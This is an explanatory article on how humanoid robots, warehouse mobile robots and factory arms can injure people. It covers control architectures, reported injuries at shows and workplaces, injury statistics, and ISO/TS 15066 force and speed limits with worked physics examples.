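# Humanoid and warehouse robots that could injure people: how they fail and how the hazards are assessed before deployment

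## What are these robots, and what decides how they move?

Robot safety is the part of machine safety that deals with how robots can injure people and how to prevent it. For most of its history, the field dealt mainly with factory arms, and the main precaution was to fence them off. Now wheeled robots carry goods through aisles where people walk, and several companies sell humanoids, machines with two arms and usually two legs, for workplaces designed around the human body. Neural networks trained on data also produce more and more of the movement that engineers used to program step by step, which makes it harder to predict what a robot will do. Before such a machine is put to work, somebody has to establish how it could hurt people and whether the precautions are good enough.

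### Arms, mobile robots and humanoids

A robot arm is a chain of motorised joints on a fixed base, with a gripper or tool at the end. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses the international standard's definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". Small arms weigh 20 or 30 kg and lift perhaps 5 to 10 kg. The largest, in foundries and car plants, weigh several tonnes and lift a tonne or more. A fast arm can swing its tool at several metres per second. Most arms stand in a workcell, a fenced or sensor-guarded area that people may not enter while the robot moves. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, describes the safety rules for these cells as mature. Collaborative arms, or cobots,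 work near people without a fence, provided that they avoid contact and that any contact that does happen is too weak to be likely to injure anyone.

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is a wheeled, driverless vehicle that carries goods and plans its own route. Most AMRs travel at about walking pace, 1 to 2 metres per second. The vehicle may weigh anywhere from under 100 kg to most of a tonne, and its load can weigh more than it does. A loaded AMR is usually the heaviest robot that a warehouse worker meets without a fence in between. Some warehouse fleets, especially those that carry whole shelving units, run on floors closed to people. Many other AMRs share aisles with pedestrians and forklifts and rely on a laser scanner near floor level to stop them before they hit anyone.

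Across a database of more than 160 humanoid models, Prather and Keller give an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. Nearly all have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic, and some roll on a wheeled base. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, is one of the few with a record of paid warehouse work. The current model is about 175 cm tall, weighs 64 kg and carries 16 kg, according to Metavert's *Agility Robotics*. Its successor, Digit 5, is due to reach its first customers in 2027 and weighs 129 kg and lifts 22.7 kg, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Digit 5 is about twice as heavy as the current model but lifts only about two-fifths more, and the added weight could do more harm if the robot fell on someone.

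At present, nobody should be where a humanoid could fall on them. Agility says that the humanoids it has deployed have worked inside safeguarded workcells, which keep staff away from both moving limbs and falls. *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, a customer story from NVIDIA, the chip company whose simulator Agility uses, says Digit works "alongside human crews" at a warehouse in Georgia. The story is marketing copy, and it fits Agility's account only if "alongside" means in the same building.

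### Resting and balancing

If the power fails, a typical autonomous mobile robot (AMR) rolls to a stop. An arm on a fixed base holds its position once the brakes in its joints close. Both machines are statically stable, meaning they can rest safely without using motors or software.

A dynamically stable robot must keep actively balancing and may fall if it loses power. Most legged humanoids are of this kind. A rough model shows how little time is available. Treat the robot as a mass on top of a stick of height *h*, leaning at a small angle θ from the vertical. Gravity makes the lean accelerate in proportion to its size:

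θ″ = (*g*/*h*) θ

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The solution grows exponentially, with a characteristic time of √(*h*/*g*). For a mass 0.9 m above the floor that is 0.3 seconds, so with no correction a lean of 1 degree becomes one of about 14 degrees within a second. A real humanoid without power may go down differently, because its knees and hips fold too. Prather and Keller expect a machine of 60 kg or more to "tumble or slump" after a catastrophic failure and to trap whatever is below it; they mention pets, toddlers and the elderly.

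Cutting the power usually puts a robot arm or an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) in a safe state, the condition designers want a machine to enter when something goes wrong, but it can cause an accident with a walking humanoid because the robot may fall.

### From an instruction to a motor

At a site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) bring totes (plastic crates) to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor. Agility's fleet software, Arc, coordinates the handover. Suppose the instruction is "move that tote". It passes through several layers of software before reaching the motors, and each layer sends a more detailed request to the one below.

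At the top, a task planner breaks the job into steps: walk to the AMR, grip the tote, lift, turn, put it down. The planner can be an ordinary program that works through a fixed set of states, or a language model like those behind chatbots. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes trials of both. In a grocery-shopping demonstration with Digit, a detector picked out objects in the camera image, software calculated their 3D positions, and a conventional planning loop ran the sequence. In another trial, the engineers used Google's Gemini model to prompt the robot.

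Many newer robots have a learned policy below the planner, which is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements, so it can also do part of the planner's work. These networks learn largely from examples. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* describes a mixture of traditional control, demonstrations by people operating the robot remotely, and refinement in simulation.

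The policy might output a path for the two hands. On a fixed arm, a well-understood formula then gives the joint angles that put the gripper where it should be. Legs complicate this because different physics applies when a leg swings through the air than when its foot presses on the floor, and every step switches between the two. Engineers often simplify the problem by keeping both feet planted while the hands work, but this limits the robot's reach and prevents it from stepping to recover from a stumble.

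Agility's alternative is a balance controller that is a small neural network, with fewer than a million parameters. It was trained entirely in simulation, over decades of simulated time that took three or four days to compute. According to NVIDIA, the engineers varied aisle widths, floor friction and the force of shoves, then ran the same network in a second simulator to find errors that depended on how the first one modeled contact physics. The controller receives target positions and orientations for the hands and torso and works out the joint movements, including steps, that will reach them without a fall. If somebody shoves the robot, it should step to recover and then return to its place. A humanoid that is "standing still" near a person may therefore put a foot somewhere that was not part of any planner's instructions.

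The bottom layer consists of the motor drives, which feed current to each joint, and sensors that report the joint's actual position to the layers above. The layers run at very different speeds. A planner may take a second or more to make a decision, whereas balance needs correction many times a second. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) accept that slow planning and fast correction can coexist as long as their outputs stay consistent, but point out that a target can go out of date while the computer is still working on it. If the AMR rolls forward 5 cm after the camera has taken its picture, Digit's hands will move to where the tote used to be unless a later image corrects them.

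An AMR has a shorter control chain, with no layer for keeping the vehicle upright. Fleet software assigns the job, a route planner picks a path, and a drive controller sets the speed of the wheels.

### The safety controller, and what counts as a risk

An automatic garage door illustrates the basic terms of machine safety. The descending door is a hazard, meaning a potential source of injury, and a crushed hand is the harm. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is, so the same door carries more risk in a house with small children than in a depot locked at night. To reduce the risk, manufacturers fit a light beam across the opening, and the door goes back up if anything breaks the beam.

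That reversal is a safety function because its failure would raise the risk of injury. Opening the door by remote control is an ordinary function, and if it fails, the owner notices at once and nobody gets hurt. If the beam fails, the door still opens and closes normally, so the fault can go unnoticed until someone is under the door. Standards therefore grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, and engineers keep them separate from the ordinary controls. Even with a working beam, a child can still catch a finger in a hinge, and this remaining risk is called the residual risk.

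A robot's safety controller does the same job as the beam and its circuit. It is a separate computer, built to a safety standard, that can stop the robot whatever the main software commands. It has its own inputs, such as an emergency-stop button, a switch on the workcell gate or a laser scanner. It acts directly on the motor drives and brakes, so it can override the planner, the learned policy and the balance controller. When a worker steps in front of an AMR, the scanner detects a leg inside the protected zone and the safety controller brakes the wheels, even if the route planner is still commanding full speed.

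A safety controller can typically enforce limits on speed, position or distance from a person, but it does not check whether the task makes sense. A robot could slowly set a heavy tote down half over the edge of a shelf, with nobody close by, and stay within all of those limits. The tote may still fall on someone an hour later.

A safety controller cannot simply switch off a legged robot's motors, because the robot could fall. Agility is designing Digit 5 to detect people, signal with lights and sounds, and then steer clear of the person, halt or sit down, whichever suits the situation. The design also includes an independent safety controller. The safety controller is on board and can intervene without a connection to the cloud, MoveTheNeedle.news reports. It is still in development. Agility also calls its neural balance controller an "always on" safety layer, but this network is separate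 from the independent safety controller. The network helps prevent falls, but it is part of the main control software, and its mistakes are among the events that an independent safety controller has to handle.

### Who or what is steering

A humanoid can make the same gesture under pre-programmed, remote or autonomous control. In pre-programmed motion, the robot replays a sequence that someone has prepared, as welding arms do and dancing humanoids usually do on stage. In remote operation, or teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a headset or hand controls. In autonomous motion, software chooses the robot's actions based on sensor data.

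Pre-programmed, remotely operated and autonomous robots fail in different ways. A pre-programmed robot makes the same movements even if a spectator leans over the barrier, but because its path is known, a safety engineer can mark out in advance the space it will sweep. A remotely operated robot relies on human judgement, and on what the operator can see, how quickly the operator reacts and whether the radio link holds. An autonomous robot can respond to the spectator if its software detects a person and selects a suitable response, but learned policies are least dependable in situations unlike their training. Robots often combine these methods. A dancing humanoid follows fixed choreography while its balance controller makes live corrections, and when a remote operator moves Digit's hands, a neural network controls its footwork.

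An impressive public performance is therefore weak evidence of autonomy. IFR describes most current humanoid applications as specialised and says they "often require human teleoperation" (IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026).

### How many there are

The great majority of these robots are arms. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China produced 538,000 in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to ministry data reported in 周 and 刘's *上半年我国工业机器人产量超53万套* (2026). That is nearly as many as the whole world installed in 2025, so the ministry probably counts more kinds of machine than IFR does. Sales of transport and logistics robots, the category that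 covers most AMRs, rose 21% to 117,500 in 2025.

Figures for humanoid robot shipments are much less settled. The market research firm IDC's count, reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), differs from the one in Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two more counts. The highest count comes from a Chinese industry group and is reported in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

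| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | ChinaTechNews |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide | Counterpoint Research |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide, over 19,000 of them from China | TechNode |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 from Chinese makers | ChinaTechNews |
| Chinese national industry group | over 40,000 from China | 廖 |

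The industry group did not disclose its method. Some of the spread may come from what counts as a shipment. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. But those figures differ by only about a tenth, while the estimates in the table differ by a factor of two. Totals also depend on which sizes and uses are included. IFR counted only about 7,000 humanoids for 2025 because it included only machines taller than 140 cm for professional use, while IDC's total for the same year exceeded 18,000.

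Few humanoids do factory or warehouse work. IDC found that more than 85% of those shipped in 2025 went to shows, education, research and exhibitions, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint puts entertainment, research and the production of training data at over 60%, manufacturing at 13% and warehousing at 5%. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) instead puts industrial and commercial use at over 70%. The two breakdowns are hard to reconcile unless "commercial" includes paid performances and reception work. Counterpoint's shares imply that about 1,100 humanoids went into warehousing in six months. Wheeled and other transport robots sold at about fifty times that rate in 2025.

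The numbers are smaller still outside China. Agility and its American rivals Figure and Apptronik each shipped only tens of humanoids in 2025, mostly for pilots, according to IDC data in IT Brief Australia. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) summarises the company's stock-market filing, which lists more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, equal to about seven and a half years of one robot running day and night. Digit has moved over 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch alone. This is a respectable record for moving totes, but Agility's deployed robots have worked in safeguarded workcells, so the hours are much weaker evidence of how Digit behaves with a person within reach.

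## Who has been hurt so far?

Humanoids have hurt people mainly at public shows, which is unsurprising because few of them work in factories or warehouses yet. Factory robot arms have done far more harm, accounting for most of the 41 robot-related deaths that a government researcher counted in the United States. Many of the victims were repairing or adjusting the machine. In warehouses, robots probably injure more people by setting a faster pace of work than by colliding with them.

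### Public shows

The most serious injury that the press has reported from a robot show happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, where a kindergarten group had come to watch a humanoid perform. The mother of a five-year-old girl reviewed the museum's surveillance footage and described it in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). She said a staff member steered the robot up to the children, and it took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit the girl, who was standing still, on the upper lip and knocked out a milk tooth. Three more came out later, and the wound needed three stitches.

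The company operating the museum confirmed that the robot was a Unitree, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The museum says that the operator misjudged the safe distance and pressed the wrong control. By that account, the robot carried out a command while a child was too close and did not malfunction. The museum also says that the robot was rehearsing, not giving a scheduled performance, but this does not explain why small children were standing in a ring around it. The two sides settled in late August 2026, and the museum has continued its robot shows, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026).

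On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick. Children were watching from close by with no barrier. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the boy doubled over in pain but had no serious injury, and that his parents went to the police. The robot was probably a Unitree G1, according to *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. The G1 is a small humanoid weighing about 32 kg.

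The parents say staff were controlling the robot and it was not acting autonomously. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reported their claim in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), but the technology site Futurism also describes the robot as remotely controlled. The database lists the exact cause as not established. The simplest explanation is that somebody started a kick from the routine while the boy was within reach.

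An incident at a show in Chengdu in February 2026 looks more like a malfunction. A humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its preset path in a shopping centre, moved towards the crowd and knocked down an elderly spectator in the front row, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. Here too there was no physical barrier. 中国新闻周刊 does not name the make or say whether anybody was steering. A preset path suggests pre-programmed motion, but an error in the robot's estimate of its own position would look the same to spectators as a wrong command from an operator.

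*机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (母, 2026) describes a similar accident a few months later in a shopping centre in Hunan. A dancing robot walked towards the audience without warning and toppled forwards. A woman in the front row shielded her four-year-old daughter with her body, and the robot cut the woman's nose. Other humanoids have also made dangerous, unintended movements. A G1 bloodied a man's nose as it thrashed about after a fall, and a larger Unitree H1 flailed while hanging from a crane.

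A rigid barrier at the right distance would probably have prevented the injuries in Xiangyang, Urumqi and Chengdu, but tape is less effective. At a shopping centre in Linyi in March 2026, staff put a cordon around four performing humanoids and repeatedly asked people to keep back. Some children crossed the line to touch the robots, and one robot's leg struck a boy during a martial-arts routine. According to the rental company, the robot cannot promptly break off a routine once it has received the command (胡, 2026, *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*). The robot worked as built, but an operator who saw the boy coming could not have relied on interrupting the routine to protect him.

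Operators may have little preparation for such moments. A former rental worker told 胡 that a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two, and that the job requires no licence. An engineer in the same article says that many shows don't reduce the robot's torque and range of movement because they want a more spectacular performance. When 母 visited shopping centres and tourist sites in October 2026, some had fixed fences, some had only tape, and a few relied on staff telling people to stand back.

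Robots without legs have hurt bystanders too. In March 2024, a restaurant's delivery robot in Chaozhou, in southern China, knocked down a running child under four and cut the child's left brow. The restaurant could not show that it had taken adequate precautions, but the child's guardian had also been careless, so the court ordered the restaurant to bear half the loss. 方 (2026), in *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, discusses this case and a 2016 accident at a Shenzhen technology fair, where a staff member pressed "forward" instead of "back" and drove a robot into a glass display. The broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer explained that the robot's open face cover had switched off its obstacle sensors.

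### Factories

In 2021 an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, started work on three robots without realising that one was still running. The robot pinned him against a surface and dug its claws into his back and arm, drawing blood, until a colleague hit an emergency stop. The engineer then fell down a chute for scrap metal. Ivanova (2023), in *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, takes these details from the news outlet The Information, which relied on two unnamed witnesses. Tesla did not respond to Ivanova's questions, but it had sent the county an injury report that mentioned a robot and a "laceration, cut or open wound".

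As far as anyone knows, the arm was carrying out its ordinary movements, and the failure was letting a person reach it while it still had power, so "attacked" is the wrong word. The standard precaution in factories is called lockout. Before working on a machine, a worker cuts off its energy and puts their own padlock on the switch, so that nobody can turn it back on while they are inside.

In February 2019, a robot arm struck a worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which draws on a record from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The worker had gone into a machine to find a fault in a laser and closed the door behind them, unintentionally defeating a safeguard. The door had an interlock, a switch that normally keeps a machine from running while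 the door is open. Such a switch detects the position of the door, not whether anyone is inside, so closing the door can allow the machine to run with a person in it.

The count of 41 deaths comes from Larry Layne, a researcher at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Ivanova gives the period as 15 years, but the title of Layne's paper, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), indicates 26, or about 1.6 deaths a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, and in 78% a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Ivanova reports that the "vast majority" of the victims were maintaining a robot, without giving a percentage. This makes sense, since maintenance workers have to go inside the fences that protect everyone else.

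The best US source on nonfatal injuries is the reports that employers must send to OSHA when a worker is hospitalized, has an amputation or loses an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 accidents involving robots in these reports from 2015 to 2022.

| Kind of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
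| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

Mobile robots were involved in 30% of the 77 accidents found in the federal data. A heavy vehicle that is low to the ground would be expected to break legs and feet. The true number of accidents is certainly higher than 77, because more than twenty states run their own safety programmes and their reports do not go into the federal data. The search also misses any report in which the employer did not mention a robot.

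Layne's data end in 2017 and the OSHA reports end in 2022, before many humanoids were at work. Both studies therefore cover older kinds of machine, most of them behind fences. They are good evidence that maintenance is dangerous, but they don't show how often a humanoid would injure the people working next to it.

### Warehouses

A warehouse robot can injure a worker without touching them. In a conventional warehouse, pickers walk the aisles and collect goods from the shelves. In many robotic warehouses, vehicles bring the shelves to pickers, who stay in one place. The pickers walk less but repeat the same reaching, bending and lifting many more times an hour, which is likely to strain their backs, shoulders and wrists. Better scanners and brakes would not prevent this strain, because it occurs when the vehicles are working as intended.

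The investigative outlet Reveal found higher injury rates at Amazon's more automated warehouses than at its others. It blamed production quotas, which in some cases had quadrupled after the robots arrived. Amazon rejected this and told Ivanova that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower injury rates than its other sites. A Washington Post analysis put Amazon's injury rate at more than double Walmart's, which Amazon also disputes. The comparison with Walmart is weak evidence about robots because the two companies differ in many other ways.

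*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) offers a better test by comparing injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. Severe injuries were about 40% lower at the robotic sites, but less severe ones were about 77% higher. A plausible explanation is that robots took over some of the heaviest and most dangerous work and left people with faster, more repetitive tasks.

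A result like this can make robotic warehouses look more dangerous if every injury is counted, or safer if only severe ones are. If a conventional warehouse had 30 severe and 30 minor injuries a year, the study's percentages would give a robotic one 18 severe and 53 minor injuries. The total would rise from 60 to 71, despite 12 fewer severe injuries. Amazon told Ivanova that injuries requiring time off work had fallen by 69% since 2019, a measure that leaves out most minor strains. But if Amazon's claim about robotic sites covers injuries of every kind, it does conflict with the study.

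Injury rates for whole warehouses combine strains, collisions, falls and other injuries, so they cannot show how often a vehicle hits somebody. The OSHA reports are more specific, and record 27 severe injuries from mobile robots in eight years across all the industries they cover. That is few for a country with so many warehouses, even allowing for missing reports. But it does not prove that sharing an aisle with an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) is safe, because many fleets run on floors closed to people and nobody has published how many hours the other fleets spend near pedestrians.

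### What is missing from the record

No injury rate can be calculated for humanoids near people, because neither the number of injuries nor the number of hours is available. Agility's published hours do not help, because they come from workcells. One Chinese rental platform said that nearly 1,000 robots had performed in almost 200 shows in the first week of October 2026. Families with children made up more than 80% of the audience. With that much activity, a handful of reported injuries in a year could mean that shows are fairly safe, or that most injuries never reach the press.

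Press coverage of these injuries depends heavily on video. The Urumqi case spread within days because the boy's mother posted a clip. In December 2025 a G1 copying an engineer's movements kicked him in the groin, and newspapers in several countries covered it after Elon Musk replied to the video with a laughing emoji. The girl in Xiangyang lost four teeth in November 2025, but her case did not become widely known until August 2026, when her family was arguing over compensation.

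The law fills few of these gaps. OSHA's reporting rule covers workers, so a spectator's injury at an American show would not appear in its data. In China, experts interviewed by 中国新闻周刊 were still calling for a requirement to report accidents in public places. A lawyer interviewed by 胡 says that traffic police determine who was responsible for a car crash, but robot accidents often have no neutral investigator, so victims have to sue. The lawyer adds that insurers have almost no past claims to base premiums on.

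Public databases have the same problems and can add their own errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort and summarise news stories. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* attributes the Xiangyang injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", whereas the museum says that an operator made a mistake. In the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, the software classed most articles about the kick as reports of an incident, but classed one as a report of only a hazard because it mentioned no injury. Counts of such entries therefore depend partly on how journalists worded their stories.

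The cause of an accident usually remains unclear even when the accident is well reported. A video shows the robot's foot hitting the child, but not whether the robot failed to detect her, received a wrong command or was working in conditions it was not built for. The operating logs might show this, but 方 points out that the companies hold them. The family in Xiangyang repeatedly asked for the logs and the operator's training records, but had received neither by late August 2026. In September, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes that allows people to ask the court to collect such evidence if they cannot obtain it themselves.

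## How can contact with a robot injure a person?

A robot can hit someone, squeeze them against a wall, fall on them or drop something on them. The harm depends on the speed, mass and surface shape of the part that touches them, and on whether they can move away. For contact with light, slow robot arms, engineers have force limits based on experiments and a formula that converts these limits into a maximum speed. A loaded autonomous mobile robot (AMR) at walking pace and a falling humanoid both far exceed those limits.

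### Impact and clamping

In a free impact, the robot hits a person who has room to recoil. The force rises as the flesh compresses, and drops once the person is moving as fast as the robot. The kick to a boy's stomach in Urumqi was probably a free impact.

Clamping happens when the robot presses part of the body against something that does not give way, such as a wall or a workbench. The person cannot recoil, so their tissue absorbs nearly all the energy of the moving part, and the motors may keep pushing afterwards. Clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. An impact can turn into clamping if it knocks somebody back against a shelf. A humanoid can also clamp a person without another object, by trapping fingers in a folding elbow or knee, or the whole body between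 its arms.

### The limits in ISO/TS 15066

Power and force limiting means keeping a robot slow, light or weak enough that contact stays below pain and injury limits. The usual limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robot arms, and the current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, repeats them unchanged. Under the specification, accidental contact may not cause even a slight injury or load the body beyond the point where pain begins, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

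Many of the limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person first felt pain. They measured pain because there is almost no good data on mild injuries. Pain usually starts before damage does, so a robot that causes no pain should cause no injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that most injury thresholds come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which reveal little about when a living person starts to bruise. According to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, other researchers have struck pig skin, which resembles human skin.

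The Mainz researchers pressed on people's bodies but did not strike them. For contact that lasts less than half a second and leaves the person free to recoil, ISO/TS 15066 allows twice the force it allows for clamping in most parts of the body, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later tested brief contact directly. In tests on over 100 volunteers between 2015 and 2019, it struck people with a pendulum and pinched them with a pressure probe, then calculated new limits for both kinds of contact at all 29 places on the body.

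ISO/TS 15066 also gives each body region a stiffness and an effective mass, meaning the mass that takes part in the impact. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list twelve regions, including these five:

| Body region | Clamping limit | Brief-contact limit | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
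| Skull and forehead | 130 N | none given | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Face | 65 N | none given | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg |

A newton (N) is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple, so the chest limit for clamping, about 140 N, is roughly the weight of 14 kg. The lower leg is treated as having the mass of a whole adult, 75 kg, because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it back from a blow.

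ISO/TS 15066 sets no higher limit for brief contact with the head. Its guidance is instead to prevent contact with the skull, forehead, eyes, ears, face and larynx wherever reasonably practicable. Skin pain is a poor guide to brain injury, because a sudden jolt can injure the brain without breaking anything. Some researchers therefore estimate the risk of concussion from how fast a blow transfers energy to the head. Pressing a probe against a cheek also would not reveal how vulnerable the eyes and teeth are.

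The specification also sets separate limits on pressure, which is force divided by contact area, because a force that is harmless from a padded forearm can cut when it comes from a metal corner. If pressure is the stricter limit, halving the contact area halves the permissible speed, so a safe arm can become unsafe when its gripper is changed or it picks up a sharp object.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

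A robot cannot know in advance how hard it will hit somebody, but it can limit its speed. To convert a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents flesh, with stiffness *k*. When it compresses until the force reaches *F*, it stores the energy

*E* = *F*² / 2*k*

That energy comes from the robot's motion. Not all of the motion goes into the spring, because the person starts to move too. At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses travel at the same speed, and conservation of momentum determines that speed. Subtracting the energy they still have at that moment from the energy the robot arrived with leaves

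*E* = ½ *μv*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R

Here *v* is the speed of the robot relative to the person, *m*_H is the effective mass of the body part and *m*_R that of the robot. The quantity *μ*, called the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of them. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within its limit:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

For example, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg might bump into someone's chest. The reduced mass is 8 kg, the chest's stiffness is 25,000 N/m and the limit for brief contact is 280 N. To stay within that limit, the robot may move at up to 0.63 m/s, about half of walking pace. At that speed, the chest absorbs 1.6 joules (J), roughly the energy of a 160-gram apple falling one metre, and compresses by about 11 mm.

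A person whose back is against a wall cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the human mass as infinite in that case, so that *μ* becomes the robot's full 10 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 N, the permissible speed falls to 0.28 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but leaves the mass unchanged, and the permissible speed would then be 0.31 m/s.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) notes that the specification assumes the robot and the person do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula does not need this assumption, because the force peaks before any bounce begins. The estimate of the robot's effective mass is a more serious source of error. ISO/TS 15066 takes it to be half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole payload, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts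 as 10 kg. The true value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. The estimate is often too high, which makes the robot move more slowly than it needs to, but in some postures it is too low and permits a speed that could hurt someone.

The body region matters just as much. The same 10 kg robot may touch a hand at 1.4 m/s but the shin of a standing person at only 0.36 m/s. Most factories set the robot's speed for the worst contact that could reasonably happen. In principle, a robot could use cameras to recognise which part of a person is in its way and adjust its speed, but most factories do not rely on this.

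### Vehicles, legs and feet

If an AMR and its load weigh 300 kg together and the vehicle hits somebody in the shin, the formula gives a permissible speed of 0.14 m/s, a tenth of walking pace or less. A soft bumper with a tenth of the shin's stiffness would raise this to about 0.45 m/s, which is still too slow for most warehouse work. These figures are only illustrative, since the limits are meant for robot arms. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists applications involving mobile platforms among the exclusions from ISO 10218-1:2025, the companion standard for robot makers. The low speeds still show why a heavy AMR has to stop before it reaches a person and cannot rely on a gentle impact.

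A vehicle does more harm by pinning a leg against a rack than by bumping it. If half of the vehicle's weight rests on the driven wheels and the tyres grip reasonably well, strong motors could push with almost 900 N, about seven times the clamping limit for the lower leg. Stopping the motors ends the push, but the brakes may hold the vehicle against the leg, so someone nearby needs a quick way to release the brakes. A wheel that rolls onto a foot may press down with a quarter of the vehicle's total weight, over 700 N, on an area of a few square centimetres. These forces are consistent with the leg and foot fractures in the American accident reports.

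Smaller vehicles can also injure people. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that a delivery robot repeatedly struck and injured a woman. A robot that doesn't detect a contact may drive into the same person again.

### Falling robots and falling goods

A 65 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor can release about 570 J when it topples. That is more than 350 times the 1.6 J in the chest example. Agility's Digit 5, at 129 kg, would release about twice as much if its centre of mass were at the same height.

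Only part of this energy would reach a person. An adult who trips also releases several hundred joules but is often only bruised, because the floor, the hands and the bending knees each absorb some of the energy. The share of a robot's energy that reaches a bystander depends on what the robot hits first, whether its joints fold or stay rigid, how soft its shell is, and where the person is.

How hard a falling robot hits someone depends heavily on the person's position. A robot that pivots stiffly about its feet has released about 77 J when it leans 30 degrees from vertical, and 290 J at 60 degrees. It would hit someone standing close by early in the fall, but would hit a small child or someone kneeling later, when it is moving faster. The top of a rigid robot 1.8 m tall would be travelling at about 7 m/s as it reached the floor. Even the early collision involves far more energy than the chest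 limit allows, although a broad, padded surface hitting a shoulder would do much less damage than a metal hand hitting a temple.

A robot that falls on a person can also injure them by pressing on them after the impact. A 65 kg robot weighs about 640 N, and a quarter of that weight resting on someone's chest would exceed the clamping limit. A toddler could not push the robot off, though a healthy adult perhaps could.

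Goods can fall on a person even when the robot stays upright. If Digit dropped a 16 kg tote from a height of 1.5 m, the tote would land at more than 5 m/s with 235 J of energy. Power and force limiting would not protect the person, because the robot is not touching them when the tote hits. Nor would it protect them from a tote that was left overhanging a shelf and later fell.

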